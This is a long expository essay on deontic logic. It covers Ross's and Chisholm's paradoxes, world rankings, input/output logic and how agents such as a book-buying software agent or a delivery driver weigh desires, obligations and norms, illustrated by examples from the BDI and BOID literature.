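A library that issues a second obligation for late borrowers needs a logic in which both obligations can be true together. Standard deontic logic is poorly suited to this, because the most natural way of writing such a pair in it can lead to a contradiction. It also gives several less serious wrong results, many of which come from axiom K and necessitation. These two principles also hold for goals, where the problems they cause are easiest to see.

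### Side effects

Suppose p logically implies s. Anyone who has the goal p then also has the goal s:

1. p → s is a logical truth, so necessitation gives GOALx(p → s).
2. By axiom K, GOALx(p → s) → (GOALx(p) → GOALx(s)).
3. Therefore GOALx(p) → GOALx(s).

Necessitation also makes every logical truth a goal, including those too long for x to read.

These goals are odd but cost x nothing, since x can't achieve p without them. The consequences that x merely *believes* in are worse. Dignum and colleagues discuss a common variant of K for goals:

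GOALx(p) ∧ BELx(p → s) → GOALx(s)

Under the variant, someone who wants a dentist to fill a tooth and believes that it will hurt also has the goal of being in pain. Dignum and colleagues call the variant a weakening of K, and it is weaker in that it no longer combines two separate goals into one. But here it produces a goal that K and necessitation alone would not, because "If the dentist fills the tooth, it hurts" is not a logical truth.

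Cohen and Levesque's realism has the same effect, since the filling hurts in every world the patient believes possible. Rao and Georgeff's logic avoids this by allowing a goal world with a painless filling.

Calling the pain a goal matters because goals guide behaviour. A patient whose goal is to feel pain has a reason to refuse the anaesthetic, and rule (1) of the 1998 paper makes biting down on the sore tooth a candidate goal.

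A normative goal would have the same problem if N-GOAL followed the belief variant. Suppose driver x has adopted the ten o'clock rule and believes that leaving by ten means the hospital's last box will go undelivered. Then x would have the *normative* goal that the box stay undelivered, although no authority has asked for that. If a hospital porter came out at ten to ten to fetch the box, this goal would give x a reason to stop the porter, when x ought to be relieved.

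Necessitation also causes a problem, since it gives normative goals to an agent that has never heard of a norm. An agent is supposed to have a normative goal because it believes in a norm.

K also fails for N-GOAL because an agent can adopt conflicting norms. A driver may adopt both the city's rule (q) and the depot's instruction to stay (¬q). The formula ¬q → (q → s) is a logical truth for any s, so necessitation makes it a goal, and two applications of K then lead from N-GOALx(¬q) and N-GOALx(q) to N-GOALx(s). The driver would therefore have every other goal, such as painting the van purple.

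### Desires that do not add up

Desires raise the same problem more often, since people put up with conflicting desires all the time. Write DESx(p) for "x desires that p". If DES obeys K and necessitation, then any two desires combine:

1. f → (g → (f ∧ g)) is a logical truth, so x desires it.
2. By K and DESx(f), x desires g → (f ∧ g).
3. By K and DESx(g), x desires f ∧ g.

Dignum and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to spend time with their family and wants to finish a paper, but does not want to do both at once. The two desires are consistent, since the person could write at the kitchen table while the children play, although nobody there would enjoy it.

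Dignum and colleagues reply that the problem comes from describing desires as activities. If x desires *to have spent* time with the family and *to have finished* the paper, x can sensibly desire both results together. But the meaning of "to have" is then unclear. If it means that the activity has just ended, as DONE does, both activities must end at the same moment, so x must again do both at once. If it means that the activity happened at some time in the past, a single afternoon with the family years ago satisfies that desire permanently. Dignum and colleagues conclude that a precise version may have to mention time points or intervals.

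The operator ◇, "eventually", solves most of the problem. The desires DESx(◇DONE(family time)) and DESx(◇DONE(finish the paper)) combine into a desire that x can satisfy by doing one on Saturday and the other on Sunday. But ◇ sets no date, so it can't express the paper's deadline.

Stating desires as results doesn't help when they really conflict. A long coffee in the bay and a clean record with the city are incompatible however x describes them, and K combines them into the desire for a contradiction, from which every other desire follows. Dignum and colleagues suggest using a separate operator for each context and requiring consistency only within a context. They also consider replacing the operator with a list of x's desires. Such a list may contain "p and s" but not "s and p", so it needs rules about which rewordings count. A list still looks attractive for normative goals, because each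 entry could name the norm it came from.

### Ross's paradox

In 1941, Alf Ross published the best-known result of this kind for obligations. Let m be "the letter is mailed" and b be "the letter is burned".

1. m → (m ∨ b) is a logical truth, so necessitation gives O(m → (m ∨ b)).
2. By axiom K, O(m) → O(m ∨ b).

Under the simple obligation operator, anyone who ought to mail a letter ought to mail it or burn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is strange for a duty to mail the letter to entail a duty that one can fulfil by burning it.

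According to Pigozzi and van der Torre, logicians typically attribute the oddity to how people understand "or". In the logic, O(m ∨ b) means only that the letter is mailed or burned in every acceptable world, which is true because the letter is mailed in all of them. Someone who burns the letter still violates O(m).

That defence works as long as O(m) is considered together with O(m ∨ b), but the rules of norm adoption apply to one obligation at a time. An agent that believes O(m ∨ b) and adopts it has the goal that the letter be mailed or burned. Burning the letter achieves that goal as well as mailing it does, so burning it becomes a candidate goal. To avoid this, the agent has to know which obligations someone issued and which were only derived from them by logic, and the possible-worlds clause for O does not distinguish the two.

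It is tempting to give "or" its everyday force instead. If a host says that you may sleep on the sofa bed or in the guest room, you may choose either. Standard deontic logic does not support that inference, but adding it is disastrous. Write P for "it is permitted that". Then:

1. P(s) already implies P(s ∨ g), for any g at all.
2. The new principle takes P(s ∨ g) to P(g).
3. So if anything is permitted, everything is.

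Formulas containing "and" can also give wrong conclusions. In Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox of 1958, Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. If this is written as an obligation that "Jones helps Smith and Smith has been robbed", it follows that Smith ought to have been robbed, because the simple operator makes whatever an obligatory statement implies obligatory too.

### Chisholm's four sentences

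In 1963 Roderick Chisholm described a case that nearly everyone accepts as a real failure of standard deontic logic. With g for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming", it runs:

1. Jones ought to go. O(g)
2. It ought to be that, if Jones goes, he tells them. O(g → t)
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them. ¬g → O(¬t)
4. Jones does not go. ¬g

There is nothing strange about the situation. The sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the rest. The formulas, however, contradict one another:

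- By K, formula 2 gives O(g) → O(t). With formula 1, this yields O(t).
- Formulas 3 and 4 yield O(¬t).
- Axiom D rules out having both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* points out that both halves of the argument are kinds of detachment. The first half is deontic detachment, in which the condition is obligatory, and the second is factual detachment, in which the condition is true.

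The same pattern appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, where the primary duty is to keep a promise and the secondary one is to apologise for breaking it. It also appears at the loading bay if late drivers have to phone the traffic office and punctual drivers are forbidden to.

Writing sentences 2 and 3 in the same form removes the contradiction but creates another fault:

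| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O(¬t) | contradiction |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → O(t) | ¬g → O(¬t) | sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |

The last two rows have the same faults as the two plain formulas for the late driver's duty to phone. For instance, once Jones stays at home, g → O(t) and g → O(¬t) are both true. The form O(c → q) also fails to support factual detachment.

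The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that keeping O(c → q) and adding factual detachment as an axiom collapses the system, and the proof is short.

*Whatever is true is obligatory.* Suppose p is true. Since p → p is a logical truth, O(p → p) holds. From p and O(p → p), detachment gives O(p).

One wrong conclusion is that whatever is obligatory is true. Suppose O(p) holds but p is false. The formula p is equivalent to ¬p → ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, so O(¬p → ⊥) holds. Since ¬p is true, detachment gives O(⊥), which standard deontic logic excludes.

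A van in the bay at half past ten would then be there as a matter of duty.

Assigning times to the obligations doesn't solve every version of the problem. It seems to help when a driver's duty to phone begins only after the deadline has passed. But Pigozzi and van der Torre cite a version by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot in which everything concerns a single moment and no particular agent. A holiday cottage should have no dog, but it has one. If there is a dog, there should be a warning sign, and if there is no dog, there should be no sign.

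### A stronger "if"

One repair keeps the simple operator O and changes the conditional. Mott (1973) defends this approach in *On Chisholm's paradox* and concludes that what people ought to do depends on the best world they can reach from where they are, not on a perfect one.

Pigozzi and van der Torre test a simple version, "necessarily, if c then O(q)". It makes Chisholm's sentences consistent and independent, but sentences 1, 3 and 4 then imply O(g) and O(¬t), so in every acceptable world Jones goes to his neighbours without telling them he is coming. Ideally, he would go and tell them. The simple operator gives the wrong result because it has only one set of acceptable worlds, which has to represent both the ideal and the best that Jones can still do.

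### Ranking the worlds

A ranking of worlds can represent both. For Chisholm's case it is:

| Rank | Jones goes (g) | Jones tells them (t) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (best) | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |
| 4 (worst) | no | yes |

Under the usual clause, O(q|c) depends only on the best worlds where c holds. The best world overall has g, so O(g) is true. The best world with g has t, so O(t|g) is true. The best world without g lacks t, so O(¬t|¬g) is true. These obligations are compatible with Jones staying at home. The sentences are independent. For instance, swapping ranks 1 and 2 makes O(t|g) false and leaves the others true.

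This repair gives up factual detachment, so O(¬t) does not follow from O(¬t|¬g) and ¬g. O(t) is true, because in the best world overall Jones tells his neighbours he is coming. In this logic, then, Jones ought to tell them he is coming even when he stays at home. Adding factual detachment brings the contradiction back. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, observe that logicians have answered Chisholm with two quite different conditional operators, and that each captures only part of "ought".

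"Jones does not go" leaves open whether he still could. If he could, he ought to go and to tell them, but if the last bus has left, he ought not to tell them. Some logics model the second case by deleting the worlds that conflict with a settled fact. Deleting ranks 1 and 2 leaves rank 3 as the best world, which makes O(¬t) true. But it also makes O(¬g) true, wrongly turning Jones's failure to go into a duty, because he stays at home in every remaining world.

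Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan ask more of an obligation. In their system, which Dignum and colleagues adopt, O(p|c) has two parts:

- No world with c but without p is as good as any world with both c and p.
- p holds in all the best worlds where c holds.

The ranking above still makes all three of Chisholm's obligations true, but O(t) is now false. O(t) requires every world where Jones tells to rank above every world where he does not, but he tells in the rank 4 world and does not in the rank 2 world. O(¬t) is also false, because Jones tells in the best world. If Jones stays at home, he therefore has no unconditional obligation either to tell or not to tell, which is better than having a wrong one.

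The first part of the definition also gives sensible results for Ross's letter. Suppose that mailing it is best, leaving it on the desk is worse, and burning it is worst. Then O(m) is true but O(m ∨ b) is false, because burning the letter is worse than leaving it on the desk. If the letter is confidential and burning it is better than leaving it on the desk, O(m ∨ b) is true, and "mail it or burn it" is reasonable advice.

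But the first part is very demanding, because the city's rule holds only if *every* world with a clear bay is better than *every* world with a blocked one. If a driver knocks down a cyclist in the rush to leave by ten, the bay is clear but the world is much worse than one where the bay is merely blocked. That one possibility is enough to make the obligation fail. An order that left some worlds uncompared would soften the requirement, but Dignum and colleagues give each world a number for its social worth, so any two worlds can be compared. The city would therefore have to add conditions such as "if nobody gets hurt" to its rule.

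Won argues in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* that rankings still misrepresent ordinary reasoning about violated duties, and that a correct account has to separate two functions of "ought" in such reasoning.

### A weaker logic or a smaller language

Brian Chellas's minimal deontic logic weakens the principles that produce the contradiction. Each world w has a list N(w) of sets of worlds, called its neighbourhoods, and O(q) is true at w when the set of all worlds where q holds is on the list. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's presentation, the empty set is never on the list, so no contradiction is obligatory, and whenever a set is on the list, so are all its supersets.

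The overlap of two listed sets need not be on the list, so the sets for q and ¬q can both be listed. The demands of the city and the depot can then both be obligations without making everything else obligatory. Necessitation also fails, because a world's list may be empty, in which case nothing is obligatory there, as when a city has made no rules.

In Chisholm's case, O(g) and O(g → t) no longer give O(t), so the contradiction is gone, although O(¬t) still follows from sentences 3 and 4. However, the third sentence is still a material conditional, so it is true whenever Jones goes, regardless of what he ought to do. Dropping K also blocks reasonable inferences. If a driver ought to clear the bay, and it ought to be that a driver who clears it signs the logbook, the logic does not conclude that the driver ought to sign.

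These repairs do not remove Ross's paradox, in which an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. The set of worlds where the letter is mailed or burned contains the set where it is mailed, so the larger set is also on the list.

Engesser and Ciabattoni remove it by restricting the language. In their logic, the content of an obligation or a prohibition can't be a compound such as "m or b", so O(m ∨ b) is not a formula and nobody can derive it. They take the idea partly from the Mīmāṃsā school of Sanskrit philosophy, which understood each command as having a single goal. However, some real duties are compound. A city may well require late drivers to either phone or send an email, and accept either one. A designer can express this duty by inventing a new simple sentence, "the driver reports the delay", and stating separately that it is true whenever the driver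 has phoned or emailed. But the designer has to foresee each compound that matters.

### Norms as rules

The remaining repair starts from a problem Jørgen Jørgensen raised in 1937. Logic deals with what is true or false, and commands seem to be neither. If the city says "clear the bay by ten", it makes no sense to answer "that's false". Yet some commands do seem to follow from others.

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed, accepts that norms have no truth values. A norm is a pair (c,q), to be read "if c, then bring about q". Given a set of norms G and a set of facts A, the simplest version computes

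out(G,A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

where Cn adds everything that follows logically. From the inside out, the formula means: take the facts and all their consequences, find every norm whose condition is among them, collect what those norms require, and add the consequences of that. The statement O(q) is true, given G and A, when q is in the output. Stronger versions feed the output back in as new input, which amounts to deontic detachment.

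Makinson has an example that counts against automatically inferring a conditional obligation's conclusion when its condition is obligatory but not yet met. John owes Peter 1,000 dollars, and if John pays, Peter has to give him a receipt. It would be wrong to conclude from the debt alone that Peter owes John a receipt.

Chisholm's norms are (⊤,g), (g,t) and (¬g,¬t), where ⊤ is a condition that is always true. The only fact is ¬g.

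1. The first and third norms apply, so the output contains g and ¬t.
2. The output g conflicts with the fact ¬g. If the logic feeds g back in, the second norm also applies, and the output contains both t and ¬t.
3. To avoid such conflicts, the logic looks for the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Any set with (⊤,g) in it fails, so the only candidate is the other two norms together.
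4. Of these, only (¬g,¬t) applies. The output is ¬t, so Jones ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming.

Most people expect this answer, and no other norm had to change. But O(g) has disappeared, so the output doesn't show that Jones has done anything wrong. Pigozzi and van der Torre call this the drowning problem. It is less serious than it sounds, because the norm (⊤,g) is still in G. Running the norms without the fact ¬g recovers O(g), and comparing the two results shows the violation.

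The next table compares the repairs on Ross's letter, Chisholm's four sentences and a plain conflict such as the one between the city and the depot.

| Logic | Does O(m) give O(m ∨ b)? | Should Jones tell them? | Can O(q) and O(¬q) both hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deontic logic | yes | contradiction | no |
| Ranking, best worlds only | yes | yes | no |
| Ranking, two-part definition | only if burning beats doing neither | no verdict | no |
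| Chellas's minimal logic | yes | no | yes |
| Simple contents only | cannot be written | no | yes |
| Input/output logic with constraints | yes | no | no, neither is derived |

Input/output logic fails Ross's test because its last step adds all logical consequences to the output. For the same reason, every logical truth is obligatory even when G is empty.

Writing a norm as a pair such as (c,q) also creates a problem for a theory of adoption. Rule (12) needs a belief about a norm as its premise, but a pair is not a sentence, so it can't stand inside BELx. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes granting a permission from reporting one. An official who tells a driver "You may park here for one hour" may be granting permission, while a passer-by who uses the same words reports a permission that already exists. Only the report is clearly true or false. OyX(q), "authority y has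 issued the norm q to X", is a report of this kind, so x can believe it. The norms themselves can stay outside the language, in y's rulebook.

Although that arrangement covers drivers' beliefs about the rules, it cannot handle rules that depend on what drivers believe. Engesser and Ciabattoni find that input/output logics handle such norms poorly and cannot express norms about other norms. Piazza and Sabatini (2025) write in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* that proof methods for these logics are also at an early stage.

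## How can desires, obligations and norms be weighed against one another?

A driver who has adopted both the city's rule and the depot's instruction has to break one of them. Chellas's logic can describe that conflict without contradiction but can't resolve it. The 1998 rules can't either, because rule (12) only produces a normative goal for each demand. Dignum and colleagues therefore add a decision between an agent's motives and its goals in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*.

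A B-DOING agent, named after beliefs, desires, obligations, intentions, norms and goals, decides in two stages. It first weighs its desires, its obligations to particular agents and the norms of its society, and adopts a consistent set of goals. It then looks for means to those goals and forms intentions. Existing goals also influence the first stage, since an agent strongly committed to a goal replaces it only if the alternative is much better. An agent can also lose its reason for pursuing a goal, as when someone trying to earn money wins a lottery.

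Dignum, Morley and colleagues had earlier distinguished norms from obligations in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, using the example of an office where everyone starts at nine. If people arrive then only because they have just taken their children to school, the starting time is merely a fact. Once they treat nine as the standard, it is a norm, and they keep to it even in the school holidays. Someone who always comes at ten may slowly become an outcast, but faces no set penalty. Starting at nine becomes an obligation if the employer makes it a rule of conduct and docks an hour's pay for repeated lateness.

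### Three ways to rank the worlds

The model ranks possible worlds differently for each kind of motive:

- **Desirability.** One world is better than another for an agent if it satisfies every desire that the other satisfies and at least one more.
- **Punishment.** Each world has a number for what it costs agent a to fail in its obligations to agent b, in the society that enforces them. Lower numbers are better.
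- **Social benefit.** Each world has a number for its worth to a given society. Higher numbers are better.

Obligations and norms then follow from the second and third rankings by the two-part definition of conditional obligation. Dignum and colleagues illustrate social benefit with parents who work on their children's school. Each parent gives up time, but everyone benefits from the work, and the community grows closer than it would if the parents sent money instead. A norm amounts to the claim that the benefits to the members and to social cohesion outweigh the burden on the individual.

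The desirability ranking doesn't cover every pair of worlds. If driver x can have either a long coffee in the bay or a clean record with the city, each world satisfies a desire that the other doesn't. The condition above therefore doesn't rank them, and any further comparison depends on the particular case.

The numbers for punishment are limited in a different way, because they are specific to a creditor. There is a separate ranking of x's obligations for each creditor, such as the depot or a shopkeeper. Obligations to different creditors may conflict, although those to the same creditor must be consistent. Weighing obligations against desires and norms requires first combining these rankings into one.

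### Three sellers and fifty dollars

In the 2002 paper's main example, a software agent has to buy a book as cheaply as possible. It finds the book at Amazon for $40, bids $35 in an eBay auction, and promises to buy through a broker called El Cheapo if the broker can get a price under $30. Its owner then says the book has to arrive by Monday, so the agent orders from Amazon. Just then it wins the auction, and moments later El Cheapo reports a price of $28.

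The agent now owes the three sellers $103 in total, but its owner can spend at most $50. Even the two cheapest copies would cost $63, so the agent can pay only one seller. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10, although Amazon may waive the fee for a regular customer. Failing to pay eBay damages the agent's public reputation. Failing to pay El Cheapo causes some hassle and a loss of reputation that only El Cheapo sees.

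| Seller the agent pays | Total spending | Penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $40 | public reputation, hassle with El Cheapo |
| eBay | $35 + $10 = $45 | $10 fee, hassle with El Cheapo |
| El Cheapo | $28 + $10 = $38 | $10 fee, public reputation |

El Cheapo ranks first by desire because the owner wants to spend as little as possible, though it is only $2 cheaper if Amazon charges the fee. Dignum and colleagues rank Amazon first by punishment, so they treat the $10 fee as worse than the damage to the agent's reputation. eBay ranks first by social benefit. The norms in this case require agents to meet all their commitments where possible and to put public ones first when commitments conflict, because a loss of public reputation does the most social harm.

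Each kind of motive therefore favours a different seller.

### Arrow's theorem

Could a general method combine the three rankings into one? Dignum and colleagues argue that it could not, and appeal to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about combining the preferences of voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions, which translate to motives as follows:

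1. *Unrestricted domain.* The method works whatever the separate rankings are.
2. *Social ordering.* The result is always a ranking of all the alternatives, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. *Weak Pareto.* If every motive ranks one alternative strictly above another, so does the result.
4. *Non-dictatorship.* No single motive has strict preferences that always prevail.
5. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* How the result ranks two alternatives depends only on how each motive ranks those two.

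The theorem is that, with more than two alternatives, no method satisfies all five.

The 2002 paper wrongly defines independence as requiring that only the separate rankings influence the combined one. Under that definition, the agent's choice between Amazon and El Cheapo could depend on where eBay stands in each ranking, which independence forbids. The paper's source, Doyle and Wellman's *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories* (1991), has the correct definition. Doyle and Wellman also extend the theorem to rankings that leave some pairs of alternatives uncompared, which matters here because the desirability ranking does so. Their version requires the combined ranking to compare any two alternatives that at least one of the separate rankings compares.

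The book example shows how a reasonable method can fail. Suppose the agent compares the sellers two at a time and prefers the one that ranks higher on at least two of the three rankings. By desire, the order is El Cheapo ($38), Amazon ($40), eBay ($45). By punishment, it is Amazon, eBay, El Cheapo, because paying either of the last two incurs the fee, and a bad public reputation is worse than some hassle. The norms put eBay first but leave the other two places open. If El Cheapo comes second:

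- El Cheapo beats Amazon, by desire and social benefit.
- Amazon beats eBay, by desire and punishment.
- eBay beats El Cheapo, by punishment and social benefit.

The agent's overall ranking is circular, so no seller comes out best. If the norms ranked Amazon second instead, Amazon would beat both other sellers and the agent could choose it. The decision therefore depends on how the norms order the two sellers below the top one.

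The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Susan Hurley to treating motives like voters. She argues that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank given alternatives in only one way, so a method for combining criteria need not work for every possible ranking. This is less convincing for B-DOING agents, because their desires change with their situation and they take on new obligations, and a designer wants a method that still works after these changes.

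### A fixed ranking of motives

The simplest solution is to give up non-dictatorship and decide in advance which kind of motive prevails. Dignum and colleagues describe three types of agent. A dutiful agent puts obligations above norms and norms above desires, so it pays Amazon. A social agent always puts norms first, so it pays eBay. A hedonistic agent follows its desires, so it pays El Cheapo.

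Such an agent can always decide if its first ranking always yields a decision, and it can use the next ranking to break ties. But it ignores how large the gains and losses are. For example, a hedonistic agent would ruin its public reputation to save the $7 between El Cheapo and eBay. Doyle and Wellman object that in a fixed hierarchy the top criterion prevails even when all the lower ones favor the other option. They also point out that no fixed hierarchy can reproduce majority rule, even for three criteria and two alternatives.

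The earlier paper by Dignum and colleagues includes a few more personalities, such as a "survivalist" agent that puts goals related to its own survival above everything else. This agent ranks only one group of desires above all norms, which suggests that three broad categories are too coarse for ranking motives.

### A common scale

Another way out is to express everything in the same units. Suppose the damage from not paying eBay, to the agent and society together, is worth R dollars, and the trouble from letting El Cheapo down is worth h dollars. Counting each consequence once, the total costs are:

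- Amazon: 40 + R + h
- eBay: 45 + h
- El Cheapo: 38 + R

Amazon ranks first by punishment, but it is never the best choice once the amounts are counted, because it always costs at least $2 more than El Cheapo. The agent should pay eBay if R is greater than 7 + h, and El Cheapo if R is less.

Numerical scores avoid Arrow's result only if they are comparable across motives. Scoring each kind of motive from 0 to 10 is not enough if no one knows how many points of social benefit make up for one point of desire. Doyle and Wellman expect designers to resist using comparable scores, because the numbers are too precise and someone has to supply them all.

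Dignum and colleagues object instead that fixed weights don't adapt to circumstances. Ten dollars matters less to someone with a higher income, and an obligation matters more if the creditor is someone the agent knows and trusts. Their earlier paper gives the example of a norm against deleting files, which an agent might readily violate if a file contains a virus. These are good objections to constant weights, but not to using numbers at all, because a utility function can take income, trust or the presence of a virus as inputs. Deciding how much each input should change the utility is harder.

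### Two out of three

Dignum and colleagues prefer simple rules of thumb. The agent chooses the alternative it most desires if no obligation or norm applies, or if those that apply also favour that alternative. Otherwise, it chooses an alternative that ranks first by at least two of the three kinds of motive (desires, obligations and norms).

Majority rule works well with two alternatives. If desire, obligation and norm each favour one alternative, at least two must favour the same one, and two alternatives can't form a cycle. Suppose driver x wants a long coffee in the bay and is obliged to the depot to stay until the van is empty, while the city's norm is to leave by ten. Then x stays, because both the desire and the obligation favour staying.

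They defend the rule separately for each possible majority:

- *Desires and obligations against norms.* The agent chose to take on the obligations, so it apparently considers them more important than the norms.
- *Desires and norms against obligations.* The agent's wishes agree with those of society, and breaking the obligation mainly affects the creditor.
- *Obligations and norms against desires.* Other agents may punish an agent that follows its desires, which would make its later goals harder to achieve.

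The first argument is weak. The book-buying agent took on three incompatible obligations because of when the replies arrived, which doesn't show how it ranks obligations and norms. The third argument is better, but it depends on the size of the punishment, which the rule doesn't include.

The three kinds of motive are also less independent than a vote requires. The book example includes a norm to meet one's obligations. When the agent must choose between keeping a promise and satisfying a desire, that norm supports the promise unless another norm outweighs it. The majority rule then makes the agent keep even a trivial promise when it loses a great deal by doing so. Without that norm, there may be no norm on either side, and the vote is tied at one each.

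When three sellers each come first on one ranking, none has a majority, so the rule doesn't select one. Dignum and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't work here, although they write earlier that their second argument would lead the agent to pay eBay. That argument requires eBay to be the most desirable choice, which it isn't. They suggest falling back on a fixed order, such as obligations first, norms second and desires third, which makes the agent dutiful again.

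In the story, the agent resolves the difficulty by changing the facts. It first persuades Amazon to waive the fee. The only punishment for paying eBay is now the hassle with El Cheapo, so paying eBay ranks first on both punishment and social benefit, and the majority rule selects it. The agent offers to pay eBay but discovers that the seller misdescribed the goods and that it can cancel the bid. It then buys through El Cheapo without having broken any obligation or norm.

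On the common scale, the waiver doesn't affect the choice between eBay and El Cheapo, because it lowers the cost of both by $10. The fee can affect the majority rule's result only because that rule ignores amounts.

### What remains outside the logic

For harder cases, Dignum and colleagues suggest that the agent work out the consequences of each choice and compare "scores" for the resulting states. For instance, paying El Cheapo leads to a fine, a bad reputation at eBay and the lowest price. The logic can derive these consequences but not the scores, which raise the same difficulties as the common scale.

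A clear advantage of working out consequences is that the agent can take account of norms that will apply only after it has chosen. In an example from the earlier paper, a software agent called Al has agreed to do a task for its boss, Bob, but may decide not to do it. A norm requires Al to tell Bob if it doesn't intend to do the task. The task may be trivial, but if Al can't reach Bob, dropping it will make Al look unreliable. An agent that checks the norms only after choosing finds this out too late. Al therefore has to compare combinations of actions, such as "do Chris's task and inform Bob".

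The B-DOING account explains conflict much better than the 1998 rules do. Rule (12) covers one norm and one benefit at a time, but a B-DOING agent can recognise several incompatible demands and adopt only some of them as goals. The account also doesn't need the autonomy postulate, since a social agent adopts a goal because a norm requires it, whether or not the goal serves anything else the agent wants.

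However, Dignum and colleagues leave the step from motives to goals outside their formal logic. No axiom connects the goal operator to the three rankings. The axioms therefore allow an agent to owe money to three sellers without having a goal of paying any of them. Only the rules of thumb, which are written in prose, exclude this case.

The paper also leaves combining and nesting the operators to future work, although its own example already needs this. In simplified notation, the norm that agents should meet their obligations is O(GOALx(s)|O(s)), which means that if x ought to bring about s, x ought to have the goal s. This formula puts a goal inside one norm operator and makes an obligation its condition. The paper writes such a norm in the same form for each of the three sellers, so the formulas don't give public commitments priority. That priority is the part of the norm that favours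 eBay, and it appears only in the description of the example.

The agent's beliefs about norms are also missing. The social-benefit ranking belongs to the society, so it is the same whether or not x has heard of the norm. The earlier paper recognises that agents can be wrong about norms and suggests treating norms as a form of belief, but then assumes that the norms are fixed in advance.

Later researchers looked for ways to settle such conflicts without numbers. In *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and Normative Goals*, Modgil and Luck have agents weigh arguments for and against complying with a norm. They want to avoid both leaving compliance entirely to the agent, which may harm the system as a whole, and enforcing norms rigidly, which may obstruct the agent's goals for no good reason. In *The rationale behind the concept of goal*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues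 replace separate desires and goals with a sequence of acceptable outcomes, such as "buy from El Cheapo, or failing that from Amazon". The agent's beliefs and norms then filter this sequence.

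## How do rules with exceptions turn obligations into goals?

A filter of this kind lets an option through unless a belief or a norm rules it out. Ordinary implications can't do that. If believing in a norm implies having the goal of obeying it, then driver x has that goal whatever else is true, even if the hospital's box is still on the van. Whoever writes the implication has to add conditions such as "no hospital is waiting" and "the engine works", and can never list them all.

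A default rule replaces the list with a consistency check. It consists of a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a conclusion. As Piazza and Sabatini explain it, anyone who has proved the prerequisite may draw the conclusion, so long as the negations of the justifications are not provable. In a *normal* default the justification is simply the conclusion itself. Norm adoption then looks like this, with the justification after the colon and the conclusion after the slash:

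BELx(OyX(q)) : GOALx(q) / GOALx(q)

If x believes that the city has issued the norm, and nothing x accepts excludes the goal of a clear bay, x has that goal. Suppose a stronger rule about hospitals gives x the goal of staying, GOALx(¬q). By axiom D, GOALx(q) is false, so the default doesn't apply, although x still believes in the norm. Once a porter has fetched the box, the default applies again. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, because a new fact can remove an old conclusion.

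If rule (15), on taking over a colleague's belief, is also a default, and two colleagues disagree about the ten o'clock rule, x has two *extensions*. An extension is a consistent set of conclusions that no further default can enlarge. Here one contains the first colleague's version of the rule and the other the second's. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever is in at least one extension, while a sceptical reasoner accepts only what is in all of them.

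### Four sets of rules

Broersen, Dastani, Hulstijn and van der Torre (2002) build a whole agent from rules like these in *Goal Generation in the BOID Architecture*. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and the agent has a set of rules for each. The rules have the form "if a, then b" and contain no modal operators. Only the set a rule is in determines whether the agent expects b, is obliged to bring it about, has already decided on it or wants it.

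Every rule has a priority. The agent builds its conclusions step by step:

1. It starts with the facts it has observed.
2. It looks for applicable rules. A rule is applicable if its condition is already among the conclusions and neither its own conclusion nor the negation of that conclusion is.
3. It applies the applicable rule with the highest priority. If several rules share the top priority, it follows each possibility separately.
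4. It repeats this until no rule is applicable.

The result is consistent because step 2 prevents the agent from adding the negation of anything it has already concluded. The agent's goals are the conclusions that came from obligations, intentions or desires.

For the loading bay, let a be "x's van is in the bay this morning", k "x has a long coffee in the bay", and s "x phones the traffic office". As before, q is "the bay is clear by ten". Driver x has five rules and no intentions yet:

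- Belief 1: q → ¬k. Leaving by ten means no long coffee.
- Belief 2: k → ¬q. A long coffee means that the bay is not clear by ten.
- Obligation 1: a → q. x ought to clear the bay.
- Obligation 2: ¬q → s. If the bay is not clear by ten, x ought to phone.
- Desire 1: a → k. x wants the coffee.

Beliefs have the highest priority in both runs below, and only the order of obligations and desires changes.

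| Step | Obligations above desires | Desires above obligations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | a | a |
| 1 | q, by Obligation 1 | k, by Desire 1 |
| 2 | ¬k, by Belief 1 | ¬q, by Belief 2 |
| 3 | no applicable rule | s, by Obligation 2 |
| Goals | clear the bay | have the coffee, phone the office |

After step 2, the desire for coffee is no longer applicable in the first run, and the obligation to clear the bay is no longer applicable in the second. But even the selfish driver gets a goal from an obligation, because no desire opposes phoning.

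Four sets can be ranked in 24 ways, and beliefs come first in six of them. Ranking beliefs lower leads to wishful thinking. Suppose the engine is dead and x believes this means the bay won't be clear by ten. If obligations rank above beliefs, x first concludes q from the obligation, and the belief about the engine then no longer applies. So x plans the morning as if the van would move.

If x decided last night to meet a colleague for coffee in the bay, the rule a → k is also an intention. An agent that ranks intentions above obligations then keeps the appointment and phones the office, even if it ranks obligations above mere desires.

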